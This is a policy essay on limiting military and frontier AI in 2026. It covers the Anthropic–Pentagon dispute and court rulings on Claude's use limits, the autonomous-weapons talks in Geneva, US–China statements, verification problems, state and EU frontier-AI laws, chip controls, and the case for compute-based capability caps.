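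The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls the post Secretary of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Such a clause removes limits that exist only because a company wrote them, while uses forbidden by statute stay forbidden.

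Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use a law for companies essential to national security to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

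Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made it formal on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said that "I think we are very close here."

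The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also argued that it could not rely on Anthropic. Michael cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael feared the company might make its software stop working. Michael also said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits.

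Nobody planning for a missile attack would want to depend on that phone call. The arrangement also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the head of Anthropic. The objection that Anthropic might shut Claude down remotely was much weaker. Judge Rita Lin found that once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or turn it off. The company also cannot see what anyone asks the model to do.

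Those findings helped Anthropic in court, but they also show how little its limits could do. If the Pentagon had signed the contract and then used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had no way of knowing unless somebody told it.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the forbidden things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is true, the dispute was over who may set the limits. A sceptic might ask why the Pentagon would fight so hard to remove limits on things it did not want to do. It may have been concerned that if it accepted two limits from one supplier, other suppliers could ask for more.

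### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight the designation in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal.

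Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue there defines the risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, read it to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Having no off switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

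Judge Henderson dissented. The same law also refers to sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she thought "manipulate" must mean something hostile and deceptive too. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Under the majority's reasoning, a developer with more effective limits might be easier to exclude, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that developers will uphold use norms. A customer can break a contract without the developer finding out, so a developer that wanted its limits to hold might train the model to refuse the forbidden work. But training a model to refuse is close to what the majority counted as manipulation.

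Arguments on both sides also relied on the unpredictability of AI. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Anthropic had much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was still buying black-box models from other companies. The administration was even working out how to use Anthropic's own Mythos model against cyber threats while it defended the designation, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

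Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, was among the Pentagon's supporters in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the government may decline to do business with a company. They disagreed over whether the government may also label the company a security risk. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not oblige the Pentagon to accept either limit.

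Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no news of a decision had appeared by early December. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

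### The other suppliers

Hegseth had told Amodei at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI was a rival.

Anthropic got help from inside the industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, and another from four technology trade associations. But a company can oppose a competitor's punishment without adopting the same limits.

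A limit that suppliers impose on a customer works only if all of them impose it. Suppose an army can choose among five good suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only 33% (0.8⁵). In practice, how the customer treats the first supplier to refuse affects what the others do. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It could afford the loss and still went public in November, but a smaller company might have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

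Anthropic kept its rule, at considerable cost. But the rule governed only what Anthropic would sell, so it did not stop the Pentagon from turning to another company's model for the uses Anthropic had refused.

A statute would be much harder to get around, because even an "any lawful use" clause doesn't allow what a statute prohibits. Congress could write either limit into law, and officials would find it awkward to object, since the Pentagon has said it wants neither use. The limits would then depend on Congress rather than on five companies holding out together.

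### How clear were the red lines?

In *The Situation*, a column for the legal site Lawfare, Wittes (2026) backed Anthropic's lawsuit but made one of the sharper criticisms of the two limits. He thought the company had not made clear what it was forbidding.

Wittes pointed out that governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Amodei had defined full autonomy as taking people entirely out of selecting and engaging targets. But Wittes asked whether Anthropic would object to Claude running a defence against drones and missiles. Such a system aims at machines, yet its falling debris regularly kills people. He also suspected that the weapons dispute was largely hypothetical, because Anthropic was willing to help with research and the American military did not yet field the kind of weapon Anthropic had ruled out.

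Surveillance was the bigger problem because the Pentagon probably had real uses in mind. "Mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. It could cover filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists, which is lawful, or collecting Americans' messages in bulk without warrants, which is not. The Pentagon had already agreed to stay within the law, so Anthropic's limit mattered only for lawful surveillance, and the company had not said which kinds it prohibited.

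Wittes suggested limiting the ban to secret collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process, by any means from hacking to satellites. Claude could still analyse data the government had obtained in some other way. This ban would be clearer, but it would leave out such analysis, which may be the most important use. A security service can often gather or buy far more records than its staff could read, and AI could read them all. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", a worry that applies to analysis at least as much as to collection.

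### A reason that may expire

Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's systems were not reliable enough and proper guardrails for them did not exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He did not say that machines should never decide whom to kill, and Wittes concluded that he was objecting to current technology and not making a point of principle.

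A norm that rests on an AI system's poor reliability lasts only until the system becomes reliable. Suppose soldiers misidentify one target in 100 and an AI system misidentifies four. If the system's error rate halves every year, it will match the soldiers' rate after two years, and the argument from reliability will no longer apply. The Pentagon could then use Anthropic's own reasoning to ask it to drop the limit, unless the company still thought the guardrails inadequate.

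Other reasons for the limit would get stronger as the weapons improved. For instance, reliable robots would be more useful than clumsy ones to a president planning a coup. A company or state that wanted the norm to last would also have to defend it on grounds like this.

The limit on surveillance has a firmer basis. Anthropic objects to domestic surveillance because it violates fundamental rights, and a more capable model would make that violation worse. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, a problem that better models could fix.

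### Geneva

States can bind themselves in a way that no supplier can. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 member states. In November 2026 the members held a review conference in Geneva, where many hoped to open negotiations on binding rules.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Supporters argued that the rules for choosing targets in the existing laws of war were written without machines in mind. Russia replied that those laws already covered autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

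The convention takes decisions by consensus, so a single member can block one. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how this worked, citing Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. It blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

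In the final hours, the countries that wanted binding rules softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The members will wait until the group has finished to decide whether the instrument will be binding.

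Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. The mandate does require the experts to produce a text, but any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can oppose one again in 2028, and armies will have had two more years to build and use the weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before the conference.

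Replacing the consensus rule with a majority vote would not have solved the main problem, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Most of the 98 states are not major military powers, and they could have written an excellent ban that did not bind the United States or Russia. The Geneva talks are evidence against the claim that limits on use are achievable because powerful states will accept them. Several of the states whose acceptance matters most agreed to little beyond further talks.

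### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Four months before the conference, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece that relies on reporting by The New York Times, says Ukrainian investigators and other experts concluded from the wreckage that operators had programmed the drone to fly towards the area. An AI system on board, running on a commercial Nvidia chip, then reportedly picked the target without any person making the final choice.

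Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees such a strike, so its investigators' account calls for some caution. If the account is correct, the drone fits the UN's definition of an autonomous weapon. Deliberately killing civilians was already illegal, however the drone chose its target. But the strike suggests that the norm the diplomats were discussing failed to restrain at least one of the states in the talks. Help Net Security reports that both Russia and Ukraine now use autonomous weapons.

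### What the presidents agreed

The United States and China have made more progress in written statements on the use of AI in nuclear weapons decisions than on any other military use of AI. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. They did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections.

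In September 2026, after a three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also promised faster work on military crisis communications. The channel does not forbid any use of AI, though it could be valuable if, for example, one side's drone fired by mistake and the other had to decide whether it was an attack.

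The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. That wording is broader and even less specific than Bessent's.

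| Meeting | Substance | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House's written account |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on crisis communications | Announcements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account only |

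The commitments became less precise as they covered more. The Lima statement concerns one decision that a few people might make once in a lifetime, though it leaves open how much of the advice behind that decision comes from AI. The Shenzhen agreement, if Bessent described it accurately, covers every military decision made with AI but requires only that people be involved. An early-warning officer who approves most radar classifications without checking them would meet that requirement.

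### Can anyone check?

If investigators read the Zaporizhzhia wreckage correctly, the drone had no parts for remote piloting, so nobody could have been steering it when it struck. That made it unusually easy to classify, and inspectors will often have much less evidence.

A drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer could run any of three programs. The first sends video to a pilot, who chooses a target and orders the attack. The second compares the video with stored images of fuel tanks and attacks the best match. The third leaves the decision to the pilot but takes over if the enemy jams the radio. An inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell which program the drone was running.

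Inspecting the software would help only briefly. Suppose inspectors visit a depot of 10,000 drones on Monday and find that every one requires a pilot's order. The army could load a different program on Tuesday. Missiles in silos are easier to inspect because they take a long time to build and are hard to hide. With drones, inspectors would need to know what the software was doing at the moment of attack.

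The best evidence would be a record of each strike, showing who chose the target and when. Engineers could probably make such records hard to forge. But an army at war would be reluctant to share them, because they would reveal how it finds and selects targets. The records also wouldn't show whether the person who pressed the button had looked at the screen.

Checking a promise about nuclear launch would be harder still. The United States and China would each have to examine the software in the other's command system, and neither is likely to allow that. Even Anthropic, which built Claude and had a contract with its customer, could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

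### Norms without inspectors

Defenders of use norms can reply that a norm may affect behavior long before it becomes law, and without inspections. Some evidence from 2026 supports them. The Pentagon declared that it did not want weapons operating without human involvement, though no treaty obliged it to say so. When the American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, it also said that humans made the final decisions. Officials evidently thought that the public, their allies or their own troops expected these assurances.

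Such statements can have practical effects. An engineer who hears that people must make the final decision may build a confirmation step into a weapon, and a commander may train crews to use it. Some weapons take many years to develop, so officers' expectations today may still affect what an army can do in the 2030s. Lawmakers and journalists can also quote the statement back to the army if it changes course. Besides inspectors, soldiers who leak documents, contractors who ask questions, and investigators who take apart wreckage can all expose violations.

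How far this works depends on what a state would gain by breaking the norm. A government will be tempted to break it when

gain > (chance that others find out) × (cost if they do)

A strong norm can deter a powerful user from violating it because allies may object and officers may resign. Inspections add to this deterrent by making discovery more likely, but the norm can hold without them if the user would gain little enough from a violation.

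Leaders have little to gain by giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Doing so might guarantee retaliation if an enemy killed them first, but it would also take the most important decision of their lives out of their hands. Most leaders already want to keep that decision, so a norm against delegating it has a fair chance of lasting even though nobody can verify compliance.

Autonomous drones offer a much larger gain. Suppose that out of every 100 piloted drones, jamming stops 60 and other defences stop 10, so 30 reach their targets. If the drones needed no radio link, jamming would stop none of them and 90 would get through. A general who could triple the number of hits by changing the software would need a very good reason not to. Disapproval from abroad may not be enough during a war, especially if the enemy has already made the change.

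A norm's wording also matters more when nobody inspects compliance. Parnell spoke of weapons that operate without human involvement, and Bessent of decisions that involve humans. People were involved in the Zaporizhzhia strike, because they programmed the drone and sent it towards the area. A norm that requires only human involvement would therefore have allowed the drone to choose the petrol station, while one that requires a person to choose each target would have forbidden it. The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to agree on language of that kind.

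## Could governments limit capability itself, and would that work better?

Governments can monitor the training of leading AI models more easily than the use of AI, because a company needs thousands of expensive chips and several months to train such a model, while an army can change a drone's software overnight. That is a good reason to consider limiting what people may build. But a limit on capability looks harder to agree on, because it would hold back a technology that states want for both their armies and their economies. In Geneva, states left open whether rules on even a single kind of weapon would ever be binding.

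People often mix up developer duties, capability limits and input controls when they talk about "regulating frontier AI". Input controls keep chips or other supplies from rivals, but leave the country that imposes them free to keep developing AI. Of the three policies, only a capability limit would stop a careful, law-abiding company from building a stronger system.

By December 2026 governments had adopted several sets of duties and some input controls. None of the four main measures was a capability limit.

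### The law in December 2026

| Measure | What triggers it | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations of training compute (a presumption) | Testing, and measures against risks such as loss of control | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
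| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US chip rule | Advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | A licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

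The power to keep a model off the market comes closest to a capability limit, but it covers only Europe, so a company could keep training the model elsewhere and use it for its own research. The Commission's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

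California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), covers several dangers that bans on weapons and surveillance miss. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must also assess the risk from using their own models internally, including models they never release, and send summaries to the state, normally every three months.

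But each company writes its own safety plan and chooses the danger thresholds in it. It must follow the plan and may not make materially false statements about it. A company that does this and reports serious incidents within 15 days may train a model a hundred times larger than its last one. The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it offers little protection against a government that misuses AI legally.

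New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions closely follow California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and requires state approval for any schedule of internal-risk summaries other than quarterly, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. New York has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

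Illinois has enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so making companies publish their practices is the right place to start. This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there, because disclosure helps only if someone can act on what it reveals.

Earlier American export controls left Chinese companies free to rent advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new licence requirement that targets such rentals. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rentals entirely.

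Chip controls can evidently slow a competitor, but they do not slow American companies. Preventing a company in Beijing from renting chips does not make a misaligned model trained in California any safer. Supporters can answer that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful, but the controls do not require them to use the time that way.

### What twenty other governments have forbidden

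Most countries have no leading AI developer to restrict, but many have written rules about AI. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions in this position, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance, using the same search terms everywhere and excluding summaries and news reports. They recorded each provision separately, noted where a completed search had found nothing, and sent their findings for each jurisdiction to an outside expert.

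Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 forbade a use of AI, 24 forbade a capability and 13 forbade an outcome, meaning a particular harm however it came about. About half of the prohibitions on use were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability.

Even most of the 24 do not limit general capability. Under ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates, for example, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, and an assessment framework in New South Wales limits self-replication. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set level of capability, so a developer could not use them to work out how powerful a model it may build.

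The survey covers bills and voluntary guidance as well as laws in force, but it leaves out defence, the United States and China. Companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models. This restricts what we can learn from the count about capability limits. A government with no leading developer in its country has little power over training but can fine a local hospital or police force, so it may write rules on use because it can enforce them.

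The popularity of use rules does not mean that they work. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not mention how anyone would notice a breach. Schwab and colleagues point out that a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a rule on use only after someone has broken it.

### Three ways to contain a dangerous technology

The most serious historical argument against capability limits comes from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They doubt that scientists' self-restraint or national standards would survive military competition, so they compare three arrangements between states:

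- Non-proliferation with norms of use: a few powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it, deny it to everyone else, and share some of its benefits. They take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model.
- Verifiable limits: every country, including the most powerful, accepts a cap on what it develops, and inspectors or other monitors check.
- International monopoly: a single international body does the most advanced work and nobody else may. An American government report proposed this for nuclear technology in 1946.

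They also warn of a fourth possibility, in which one country or company pulls so far ahead that it can dictate terms to the rest.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be the easiest to achieve, because it lets the great powers keep their advantages. It also needs less intrusive checks, since tracking goods that cross a border is easier than finding out what a country does inside its laboratories. American chip controls are already a partial form of non-proliferation. The club of nuclear powers became fairly stable because, once each member could retaliate after an attack, one more warhead added little. But members of an AI club will keep racing each other if every stronger system continues to offer a large advantage. Keeping other countries out also will not make the members' models better aligned.

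A cap would deal with that race directly. The trouble, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, is that history offers no clear case of great powers holding back the development of a powerful weapon when they had nothing to replace it. They go through the treaties that seem to be exceptions:

- The great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, but those weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it.
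- The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in space gave up something that few people then considered militarily useful.
- The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted systems that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

On this view, states limit a weapon when they can do without it. AI would then be one of the worst candidates for a cap, because nobody has a substitute for a system that can do most kinds of research.

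### The battleship treaty

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, listed in the appendix to their paper, fits the claim badly. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleship fleets, though most admirals then thought that battleships decided wars at sea. Aircraft carriers later replaced battleships, but in 1922 no navy considered carriers a ready substitute.

The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years. The strongest navies in the world scrapped ships they already had and abandoned others half-built.

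The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each warship, much as a government might limit the size of a training run, and navies found ways around it that AI developers could copy. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed by building more of them. It also provided for no inspections, and in the 1930s Italy built battleships of about 40,000 tons, above the limit of 35,000. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

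Emery-Xu and colleagues could reply that the treaty capped a familiar weapon, whereas an AI cap would stop countries from developing something new. The distinction is fair, but the treaty still shows that great powers can give up part of their main weapon when a race is ruinously expensive and each can see roughly what the others are building. It does not show that they will keep to such limits once one of them expects to win the race.

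AI also differs from battleships in that a misaligned system may be just as dangerous to the country that builds it, while a battleship was dangerous mainly to other countries. This could make a cap easier to keep, because a leader who believed in that danger would have less to gain from cheating. But a leader who thought engineers could keep the system under control would still expect to gain an advantage by cheating, so a cap depends partly on convincing the leaders of rival states that misalignment is dangerous.

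### The case for a cap

People who want a cap argue that some systems are too dangerous to build until someone knows how to control them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, made this case in detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent in one field, but it isn't general and doesn't act on its own. He would let companies keep building tools like that.

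In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who served American presidents of opposite parties. Such wide agreement is unusual, but it covers only the goal, and the statement gives no threshold or method of enforcement.

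The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of misaligned superintelligence, offered both a month later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems but bar anyone from training much stronger ones.

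A cap on capability has one large advantage over a list of forbidden uses, because lawmakers do not have to foresee how a system will cause harm. If nobody builds the system, nobody can misuse it, and it cannot escape. But because a cap does not distinguish between safe and dangerous projects, it would also stop a company from building a model that might have found new medicines, even if the company had no wish to build anything dangerous and would have succeeded in controlling the model.

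### Setting the number

MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of the usual estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Aguirre proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 operations for training, and a limit of 10^20 operations per second for running a system.

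Some arithmetic shows what inspectors would have to look for. Suppose a good AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The time a training run takes is then:

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's ceiling) | About 290 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | About 29,000 |
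| 10^27 (Aguirre's ceiling) | About 290,000 |

A building with 29,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a small town, but one with 290 chips is much easier to hide. MIRI's draft treaty therefore relies on tracking the chips themselves. Countries would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which were leading AI chips when Nvidia introduced them in 2022, and move those clusters to places that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen of the chips in the example would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the treaty could exempt the smallest clusters.

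Chips suit this kind of accounting because so few companies can make them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and check that the same number arrive at registered data centres. They would have more trouble accounting for chips sold before the counting began.

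Inspectors have to count chips and also know what each cluster is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a simple cap makes this easier than a rule separating acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing, because disputes over borderline cases delay detection. A rule on how AI may be used in AI research, such as a ban on letting AI develop stronger AI without human approval, would be open to such disputes.

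Under any such agreement, inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. Suppose a government hides 2,900 chips from them. It would break MIRI's limit after ten days, probably before anyone noticed, but it would need about 1,000 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If that were the dangerous level, other countries would have almost three years to find the chips and respond. If they had set the cap at 10^26 instead, a cheating government with a legal-looking data centre of 29,000 chips could go from the cap to double the permitted amount in 100 days.

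A low cap is safer because it leaves more time between the first violation and a dangerous system. But it is harder to win support for, since it forbids models that companies were already building in 2023. Powerful states would also want to know whether the agreement's collapse would leave them worse off than before. A country that had dismantled its largest data centres while a rival secretly kept its own would be in a very bad position.

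Great powers have sometimes accepted intrusive checks. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases and stationed some permanently outside factories. Inspecting AI would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors would have to confirm what software was running without learning the secrets in it. Cryptographic methods might help, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

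### When a smaller model does better

Training compute is convenient to limit because a company can calculate it before training begins, but it is an imperfect measure of what the finished model can do.

A rule that judged AI models by size would have wrongly ranked OpenAI's o1-preview above its o1-mini in mathematics. OpenAI released both models, which reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The smaller o1-mini scored 70% on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, while the larger o1-preview scored 44.6%. The smaller model also cost 80% less to use.

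The example proves less than it seems to, because OpenAI had specialised o1-mini in mathematics, science and programming, and it knew less than the larger model about most other things. Size was still a fair guide to general ability. But a small model that was excellent at AI research and ignorant of history could be quite dangerous, and a limit on training compute might not stop it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined methods such as giving a model tools, having it check its own work, and training it further on good examples. It estimated that most of these methods improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The further training typically cost less than 1%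 as much as the original training.

SB 53's computing total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the computing used when a finished model spends longer on a problem or runs as a team of a thousand agents. Aguirre's limit on operations per second addresses that gap, though inspectors would have to decide when a thousand agents count as one system.

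Better methods are a bigger problem for any cap meant to last. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, four and a half years from now, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability at the same level.

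MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods as well as large training runs. That makes sense if the aim is to stop progress, but it gives governments something much harder to police. Only a few factories make chips, whereas a student with a whiteboard can come up with a better training method. Governments would end up deciding which scientific papers people may write, and many that could accept a count of hardware would find that intolerable.

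Compute thresholds can still be useful despite these weaknesses. A threshold that triggers duties can be rough, because a mistake means only that a company does some unnecessary paperwork or that one model goes unreported. If the threshold serves as a cap, it has to be much more accurate, because a single mistake could allow the dangerous system it is meant to prevent.

### Models that are already public

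Some companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Governments cannot recall those files by adopting a cap later. If a model published in 2026 turned out to be useful for hacking, a government that adopted a cap in 2028 would still have to deal with copies all over the world, some on machines that no inspector knew about.

People could also keep improving copies of existing models. Suppose a cap forbids new training runs above 10^24 operations, and a group downloads a model trained with 10^26. The group could add skills using a small fraction of the original computation. To prevent this, MIRI's draft separately limits further training to 10^23 operations, but many useful improvements need less.

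A capability cap is much better at preventing future models than at controlling existing ones, and each release of a stronger open model reduces what a cap could still prevent. This is a reason to act early if governments mean to act at all. A cap would also need use rules beside it, such as laws against hacking and rules about what access companies may give AI agents, to deal with every model published before the cap.

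### Is a model the right thing to regulate?

The objection that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every task applies to a regulator who promises to certify models as safe, but not to one who caps capability without promising that the models under the cap are safe.

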